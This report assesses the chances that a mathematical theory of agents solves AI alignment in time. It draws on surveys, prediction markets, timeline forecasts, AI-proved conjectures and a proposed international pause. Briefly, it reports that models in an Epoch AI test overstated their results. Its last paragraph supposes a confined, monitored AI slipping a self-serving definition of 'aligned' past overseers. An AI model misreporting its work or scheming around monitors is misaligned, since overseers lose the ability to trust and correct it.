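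AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents were most excited about evaluating models and interpreting their internals, followed by ways of making today's kind of AI safer, then plans to have AI solve alignment. They were least excited about theoretical work. This category was broader than agent foundations, since it included provably safe AI designs and corrigibility research.

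The researchers rated each approach on a scale from very unpromising to very promising. Someone could rate theory low because it will probably fail, because it will take too long, or because it offers little for a young researcher to do this year. AE Studio suspected that people preferred evaluations and interpretability partly because progress there is easier to measure and brings more prestige. It also acknowledged that its own favourite approaches would probably be among the unpopular ones, so it had a reason to play down the result.

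The sample may also have included few theorists. Respondents who named their employers came from 24 organisations, which did not include MIRI or ARC. Only about 40% of respondents had worked on alignment for two years or more. The low rating is good evidence that theory was unpopular among people then entering the field, but weaker evidence about what experienced theorists would say.

People who discounted future rewards more steeply were slightly more likely to favour theory. AE Studio suggested that these people might feel less urgency about alignment. The correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. With so many traits and opinions to compare, a few weak correlations would probably appear by chance.

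AE Studio also asked respondents whether they agreed that "Current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before we get to AGI", and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". The company now says on its website that fewer than 10% of alignment researchers expect current methods to succeed in time. This percentage isn't the probability of success, because even if every researcher gave the field a 40% chance, all of them might deny that it was on track. The same respondents were not pessimistic about making significant progress before AGI, which is easier than solving alignment.

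Opinion may have shifted since then. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes researchers who had come to think by 2026 current methods might be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. A new survey might find more people who think the field is on track, but their optimism would mostly be a reason to think theory is unnecessary.

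In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, organisers asked attendees to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Of the 58 who answered, 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14 options, well behind advocacy and policy. The survey did not separate theory from other technical work. Like the stars in Open Philanthropy's guide, the answers show where people wanted extra money to go, not what they expected to succeed.

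A wider survey of AI experts would have a different problem, because most of them would probably have to guess about the prospects of agent foundations. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Agent-foundations concepts such as logical induction and natural latents are much less well known than instrumental convergence.

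### Metaculus on the control problem

Users of Metaculus, a website where people earn points for accurate forecasts, can forecast whether anyone will solve the control problem before the first "weak" AGI, a single program that passes four tests, including a text-based Turing test. The control problem covers alignment and other methods, such as restricting what an AI can do. A solution that arrives after weak AGI does not count, even if it comes before superintelligence.

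The Metaculus forecast was 10% in April 2022, according to *AI safety and timelines* (2022), an essay on the site. By September 2024 it was 1%. A version of the question on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, stood at 6% at some point before the end of 2025.

Taken at face value, 1% is the lowest upper limit that any group has put on theory's chance of success, because a theory that solved alignment before weak AGI would count as a solution to the control problem. But that deadline is early. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months later. A theory that arrived a year after weak AGI would be too late for this question but could still be in time to prevent a catastrophe.

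The 2022 forecasts also suggest that most forecasters did not think a good outcome required a solution before weak AGI. They gave a 59% chance of a positive outcome if superintelligence arrived. Even if every such early solution led to a positive outcome, those cases would account for only about 10 of the 59 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two questions have different conditions, but it implies that about five in six good outcomes would come without an early solution.

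Forecasters on another question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% if it arrives between 2040 and 2059, and 15% if it arrives later in the century. More time helps every kind of safety work, so the early fall is weak evidence about theory in particular. The later figures are more informative because a slow mathematical programme would have its best chance in the second half of the century, yet forecasters expected those extra decades to reduce the risk by only one percentage point.

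### Forecasts that pay only survivors

Metaculus also asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. 168 forecasters put the chance at 1% in mid-2026. Forecasters can't collect points for correctly predicting extinction, which distorts their incentives.

Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has a 30% chance, and the site scores her by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. If she reports a probability p and people survive, she scores ln(1 − p). If they do not, there is no score. Her expected score is

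0.7 × ln(1 − p),

which is highest when p is 0. She does best by reporting no risk at all, whatever she believes. Forecasters do not always follow this incentive. It seems to apply to the question about arrival times too, where they gave answers as high as 50%. Many of the 168 may also honestly think extinction within five years is very unlikely, since existential risk includes slower and less complete disasters. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the scoring.

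The same problem can make a solution to alignment look more likely than traders think it is. Traders on Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* bet on whether, a year after AGI, leading AI researchers and leading AIs will say they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. The price was 35%, and the market had only ten traders. The creator plans to decide the result mainly by asking three leading AIs, and will cancel the market if AGI has not arrived by 2050.

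A trader might think that if AGI arrives, there is a 20% chance of an agreed plan, a 40% chance that people survive without one, and a 40% chance that everyone is dead within the year. She can collect only in the first two cases, and the plan exists in a third of those (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 33%). A price of 35% would therefore look about right to her, even though she gives the plan only a 20% chance.

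### What would explain a good outcome

In Yudkowsky's Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, traders assume that AGI turns out "okay" and bet on the reason. An outcome is okay if the future has at least 20% of the greatest value it could have had and people alive today do not die or suffer some other awful fate. The market had 559 traders at one point after July 2025, and a later copy of the market had 593. It closes in 2200.

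| Reason for an okay outcome | Price with 559 traders | Price with 593 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Something like ordinary training on human data just works | 17% | 19% |
| AI improves slowly enough for people to experiment safely | 8% | 18% |
| Aligning ordinary AI is easier than Yudkowsky thinks | 15% | 9% |
| AI does the alignment research | 13% | 9% |
| A new and much more alignable kind of AI overtakes deep learning | 9% | 6% |
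| People delay AI and work hard enough to solve alignment first | 5% | 6% |
| Something that no option describes | 8% | 16% |

None of these answers covers theory alone, but two are related to it. One is a new kind of AI, which resembles what MIRI hoped to build from 2017 onward, and the other is a long delay, which would give agent foundations time to mature. Their combined market probability was 14% at first and 12% later. But either could come true without a theory of agents, and theory could also succeed in ways that count toward other answers. If ARC learned to explain ordinary networks, that might count toward the answer about ordinary AI being easier to align. If an AI system finished the theory, that might count toward the answer about AI doing the research.

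The market avoids part of the survival problem because every answer pays only if the outcome is okay, so the chance of disaster does not favour one answer over another. One trader commented that nobody can collect if they are dead, and this does weaken the reason to bet at all. The wait for a payout also discourages betting, since traders would rather put their money into something that pays sooner.

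The prices can also move a long way without any news. One answer, that an unaligned AI's strange goals happen to fill the universe with happy life, was priced at 3% with 559 traders, 33% in a copy with 585 and 1.3% with 593. One person reported pushing it from 1% to 8% alone. Since the prices have to add up to about 100%, a jump to 33% would cut a 6% answer to about 4% if all the others shrank in proportion. Another trader, who had bet on the new kind of AI, said that what he hoped for might not count as AI and that he bet mainly to get information to people who influence research.

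How the creator divides up the answers can also affect the probabilities. Yudkowsky warns that splitting one possibility into many stories can lead people to give it a higher total probability. In a version of the market where users submitted the answers, which had 349 traders, the answer closest to agent foundations was that corrigibility turns out to be mathematically simpler than people had presumed. It stood at 1.4%, while "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", a reference to one of the traders, stood at 14%.

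A smaller market, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome*, allows several reasons to be true. Its 25 traders gave 49% to a "huge alignment effort" and 35% to a new AI paradigm. Under the rules of a related market, MIRI's agent foundations would have counted as such an effort if they "had worked perfectly", but so would a global project to build superintelligence that took as long as it needed. The 49% therefore puts almost no limit on theory's share.

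Even a reliable market price for theory would measure only its share of the good outcomes. If a good outcome is 60% likely and theory explains 5% of good outcomes, the chance of a good outcome because of theory is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3%. If there is also a 2% chance that researchers finish a theory that applies to real AI but developers ignore it and disaster follows, theory has a 5% chance of working in the technical sense. The market price would leave out those extra two percentage points.

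The 60% also has to use the market's definition of an okay outcome. One trader thought that capturing 20% of the future's possible value would be much harder than alignment. Someone who agrees might give an okay outcome only a 10% chance, even if they think alignment will probably go well. Theory's 5% share of that would be half a percentage point.

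## How AI timelines and AI mathematicians change the odds

Most forecasts of whether theory will succeed in time combine a guess about how fast theorists are working with a guess about how soon powerful AI will arrive. New evidence about both appeared in late 2026. Several prominent forecasters moved their dates for powerful AI much earlier, which leaves less time for theory. But AI systems began to prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so theorists who use these systems may need less time.

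### A race between two dates

Suppose that a useful theory will take a years to arrive on average, and transformative AI will take b years. Suppose also that both waits are exponential, which means that the chance of arrival in the coming month stays the same however long people have already waited. The chance that the theory arrives in a short interval dt around time t is then (1/a)e^(−t/a) dt, and the chance that AI has not arrived by then is e^(−t/b). If the two dates are independent, multiplying these chances and adding up the results for every possible t gives

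P(theory first) = ∫₀^∞ (1/a) e^(−t/a) e^(−t/b) dt = (1/a) / (1/a + 1/b) = b / (a + b).

In Wentworth's 2021 forecasts, his schedule was eight years (a = 8) and the middle of his range for AGI was 12.5 years (b = 12.5). With these numbers, theory finishes first with probability 12.5/20.5, or 61%. If AGI is only two years away on average, the chance falls to 2/10, or 20%. If AI tools then made the theorists four times as fast, a would fall to 2 and the chance would rise to 50%. These calculations are only illustrations, since Wentworth did not reach his 50/50 odds this way and the other forecasters do not describe any such calculation.

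The answer depends only on the ratio of a to b. If AI makes all research four times as fast, including research on AI, both numbers shrink by the same factor and the theorists gain nothing. They gain only if AI speeds up their work more than AI developers' work.

Assuming an exponential wait also overstates a slow theory's chances when AI is close, because it gives a project that takes eight years on average a 12% chance of finishing in its first year. Research with several stages rarely finishes so early. If a theory needs four results in turn, each taking a quarter of the total time on average, its chance of getting all four before AI arrives is (b / (b + a/4))⁴.

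| Average wait for theory | Average wait for AI | Theory first, one stage | Theory first, four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 12.5 years | 61% | 55% |
| 8 years | 2 years | 20% | 6% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 50% | 41% |

All these figures are conditional on the theory arriving eventually. Someone who sees a 50% chance that the approach is wrong, or that no such theory exists, should halve them. The two dates are also not independent. An AI good enough to finish the theory could probably also speed up AI development, and an AI winter would give theorists more time but worse tools.

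### Timelines in 2021 and 2026

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, March 2021) estimated an 8% chance that someone would develop AGI by the end of 2036, and found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. Davidson considered only how long people had been trying, how many researchers and how much computing power they had used, and their lack of success so far, deliberately ignoring what AI systems could do at the time. He meant the result as a starting point that other evidence could change. Wentworth did take recent progress into account that year, and his median was still 10–15 years away.

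By November 2026, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down substantially (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They meant, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

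Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that the use of AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

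They extended the new trend in several ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from how much AI staff say the tools speed up their work gave mid-2028. The runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate had a median of February 2027. Most of these methods rely on the same few measurements from one company, so they are not independent checks. METR also would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

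The group's dates also moved closer in its two earlier updates of the year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Forecasts that change this much in three months may well change again, in either direction.

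Google DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg expect AGI nearly as soon. Hassabis expects AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In late November Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The name suggests a less demanding standard than Hassabis's.

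AI company leaders have a good recent forecasting record, though they have an interest in sounding optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and assuming that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have worked quite well. The same adjustment would turn Hassabis's three years into as many as nine, though Todd was judging much shorter forecasts.

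Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that these advances will change the world so quickly. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving fast, but think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. If they are right, AI could match the best human researchers long before it changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

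Slow adoption gives theorists more time if the danger comes mostly from AI running large parts of the economy. But if a misaligned system could do irreversible harm from inside the company that built it, their deadline depends on the system's abilities instead. Slow organisations also delay the use of the theory, because developers have to test it and change how they train their models.

### How long conjectures stay open

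Wentworth's inside-view estimate for his own project was eight years. An outside view can start from how long famous mathematical problems usually take to solve. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study of conjectures found on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, so a conjecture has about an even chance of still being open 117 years after someone poses it.

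A half-life of 117 years means an average wait of 117/ln 2, or about 169 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has a 1.2% chance of being resolved in the next two years and a 4.6% chance in the next eight. A theory with an average wait of eight years would have to arrive 21 times as fast as a conjecture is resolved. With a = 169 in the race formula, theory arrives before AI about 7% of the time when b is 12.5 and 1% when b is 2.

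The study, which AI Impacts published in 2020, covers only conjectures that people remember. Very hard problems may become famous because they resist solution, which would make the typical wait look too long. But people may also forget old problems that nobody solved, which would make the wait look too short. A theory of agents probably needs many results rather than a proof of one conjecture, though researchers who get stuck can change the question, which someone trying to prove a fixed statement cannot do.

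Another outside view estimates the chance of success from the number of years of failure so far. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success next year, after n years of failure, at 1/(n + 2). If serious work on a theory of agents began in 2014 and has failed for 12 years, the rule gives a 2/15 chance of success in the next two years, or 13%. Davidson rejected the rule for AGI because it assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, and his central assumption was 1 in 300 instead. The same assumption for theory would give a chance of 2/313, or 0.6%, over the next two years. The 12 years of failure make little difference to the 0.6% figure, which depends almost entirely on how hard one initially thought the problem was.

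### What AI has proved

All these base rates come from a time when people did the mathematics. In early November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, using a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* in The Quantum Insider, the theorem means that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through and understood the proof.

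Yates (2026) recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out, had been open since 1859. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day Lean users certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

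At the historical rate, any given open conjecture has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being resolved in a particular month. These two were resolved in the same month. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that OpenAI had also released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one in November. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, GPT 5.6 Pro solved at its first attempt a problem that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had twice spent considerable time on. The 117-year half-life is therefore a poor guide to how long a precisely stated conjecture will now stay open. These successes are not enough to estimate a new half-life, though, because news reports mostly leave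 out the problems that AI systems tried and failed to solve.

How much human help the AI needed also matters. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, using his own expertise to guide it. The 377 results OpenAI released in October needed much less help, since most of them came from a single prompt. Agent foundations has few experts, so it would benefit more from AI that needs little help than from AI that needs a specialist's attention for months.

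The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, and Alpöge said written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. Aaronson expected mathematicians to spend years distilling the ideas. For some purposes in alignment, a correct proof that nobody understands would be enough. If Kosoy's programme led to a precise statement that an AI design is aligned under certain assumptions, developers could rely on a certified proof of that statement without reading it. But such a proof would not make people less confused about agency, which is what the argument for deconfusion requires. Engineers also need to know why a result holds to adapt it to a system that does not quite meet its assumptions.

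ARC is better placed than most theorists to benefit from AI mathematicians. It already has precise conjectures about circuits and estimators, and its contest on random networks scores each entry automatically. It also wants computers to find and use explanations of networks, so people would not have to understand each one. But an AI that proves whatever conjecture ARC gives it would help explain learned structure only once ARC knew what to conjecture.

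### Choosing what to prove

Certifying the Riemann proof required a statement of the hypothesis in Lean. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, already contained one, and experts in Lean and number theory had checked it carefully. There is no agreed formal statement of what it means for a neural network not to deceive its users. If researchers chose a subtly wrong one, a proof of it could pass all the Lean and Mathlib communities' other checks without showing whether the network was safe.

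Physics World argues that posing problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them, but it also notes that some solutions require new mathematical tools, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. A system that can prove very hard theorems may therefore be able to invent at least some useful concepts.

Tests suggest that AI was much weaker at open-ended research in 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior information about the human method.

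In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Kapoor and colleagues, whose research programme includes this test, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

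These are small tests, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, Epoch AI's task had a measurable target, and the models could run experiments to see how close they were. Someone looking for the right definition of "goal" or "explanation" has no such measure of progress. The results also suggest that AI will take longer to automate AI research, so they are bad news about a but good news about b.

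Suppose half of an eight-year programme goes to finding definitions and half to proving things about them. If AI made only the proofs instant, the programme's expected length would fall to four years, and its chance of finishing before an AI expected in two years would rise from 20% to 33%. Speeding up proofs alone could make the whole programme four times as fast only if proofs took up at least three-quarters of the work.

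AI mathematicians could also help with definitions indirectly. Researchers usually judge a definition by what follows from it. Logical induction was impressive because a single criterion implied many properties that people wanted from a good reasoner. If an AI could work out the consequences of a new definition in a day, or find a case where it fails, theorists could discard bad ideas much sooner. This would speed up the search considerably if they already have plenty of candidate definitions, but it would help less if, like Wentworth and Lorell in 2025, they do not know what their next foothold will look like.

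### Can AI come up with new ideas?

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who have both worked on agent foundations, about whether current methods will soon lead to AI with new ideas of its own. Demski gave around a 50% chance that AGI capable of rapidly improving itself would arrive by 2029, while Benson-Tilsen did not think AGI was extremely likely within ten years. Benson-Tilsen also worried that people trying to reduce the risk were putting too much into plans that help only if AGI comes sooner than that.

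Demski admitted that his timeline depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median for superintelligence was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo. In the race formula with a = 8, average waits for superintelligence of 30 and 5 years give theory a 79% and a 38% chance of finishing first. A conversation that changed only a theorist's timeline could therefore roughly double or halve the estimated odds.

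Demski first argued that language models had gone from writing like schoolchildren to writing like graduate students, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, since the models learn mostly from what humans write. Demski accepted this, but argued that developers had already changed their methods twice to get past such limits. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can show it. When people rate its answers, it can improve until they can no longer tell which answer is better. When a computer grades its answers to mathematics or programming problems, human judgement no longer limits it.

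Benson-Tilsen thinks a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search but people mostly haven't. He agrees that AI keeps mastering new tasks, but asks why this should lead to truly original thinking. Demski had seen the problem himself when a model explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without any mistakes that he noticed, but then made basic errors applying the ideas in a slightly unusual way. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, the models tended to assume what they were supposed to prove. Newer models made the same mistake, but it was harder to spot.

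The two men had this exchange before the proofs of November 2026, which have made the last example out of date. Lean would reject a circular argument from a model, and AI can now prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not. It is less clear whether this answers Benson-Tilsen. Demski also described a weaker ability, that of combining everything people already know and working out what follows. In the coverage that Torres collected, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That sounds like a spectacular example of the weaker ability, though other mathematicians were already discussing what the proof's new ideas might lead to.

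An attendee at a live version of the debate compared Demski's optimism about AI progress to whack-a-mole, because he could suggest a fix for each weakness of language models but there would always be another. Demski answered that AI developers can keep trying until something works, whereas people working on safety may not survive their first serious failure. He also thought AI needed to overcome only enough of its weaknesses to take over much of the work of improving itself.

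If that happens, theorists could face their worst case, in which AI automates most of AI development, where experiments quickly show whether an idea works, but remains poor at finding the right concepts for a theory of agents. Theorists would have a short deadline and little help, as in the 20% example, or the 6% example if the work has to be done in stages. If Benson-Tilsen is right that a lack of original ideas is also what keeps AI from becoming AGI, theorists would get less help but have much more time. An AI with original ideas might finish the theory quickly, provided people could trust it and it worked on the theory before making itself much more powerful.

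### The odds during a long pause

A pause would delay dangerous AI without necessarily slowing the theorists. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and MIRI has also called for a halt. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed proposal, Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents it as a wish list, not a prediction.

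Under Plan A, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centres that each side can inspect. They let AI improve at an agreed pace until the mid-2030s, then pause when it is about as capable as the best human experts. For roughly the next ten years, vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment and other problems inside secure data centres. In the best case, they replace today's networks with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it lets people correct it. MIRI once hoped to build something close to this, but under Plan A, AI systems would do most of the research.

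If the wait for a theory is exponentially distributed with an average of a years, the theory has a 1 − e^(−L/a) chance of arriving during a pause of L years. With a = 8 and L = 10, that chance is 71%, compared with 20% when AI is two years away on average. If the theory needs four stages, the chance during the pause is 73%, so a long pause removes most of the penalty for work that has to be done in order. With AI doing much of the research, the wait could be far shorter than eight years. But no pause helps if the theory does not exist, so someone who gives it only a 30% chance of existing would put the chance of success during the 10-year pause at about 21%.

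These odds depend on a pause, which would be hard to achieve. If a ten-year pause has a 10% chance of happening, and theory has a 71% chance of solving alignment in time with the pause and a 20% chance without it, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.71 + 0.9 × 0.20, or about 25%. The possibility of a pause therefore adds only about five percentage points, unless a pause becomes much more likely.

A pause probably could not last indefinitely either. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons, including the collapse of earlier arms-control agreements and the steady improvement of chips and algorithms, which would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI in secret. The plan also assumes about 1.5% of existing chips escape detection. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using these chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. So theorists might have a decade or two,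 which is long by the standards of late 2026 but short compared with the history of most famous conjectures.

In Plan A, people trust aligned AI with the most critical powers of government from about 2040, but aligning a superintelligence is a harder problem. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if those AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of solving it, people should wait. Agent-foundations theory could then have generations to succeed, but only if people had already aligned the AIs doing the work, perhaps without any theory of agents.

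The AIs working during the pause might not be trustworthy at first. Plan A relies on confining and monitoring them, and one of their early tasks is to help make AI that does honest alignment research. Mathematics would make it easier to use their work, because people can accept a machine-checked proof from a system they do not trust, but machine-checking would not show that the system's definitions were the right ones. A misaligned AI might propose a definition of "aligned" that looked natural and led to elegant theorems but left out the one kind of misbehaviour it was planning. People would still have to understand the theory well enough to notice the omission.
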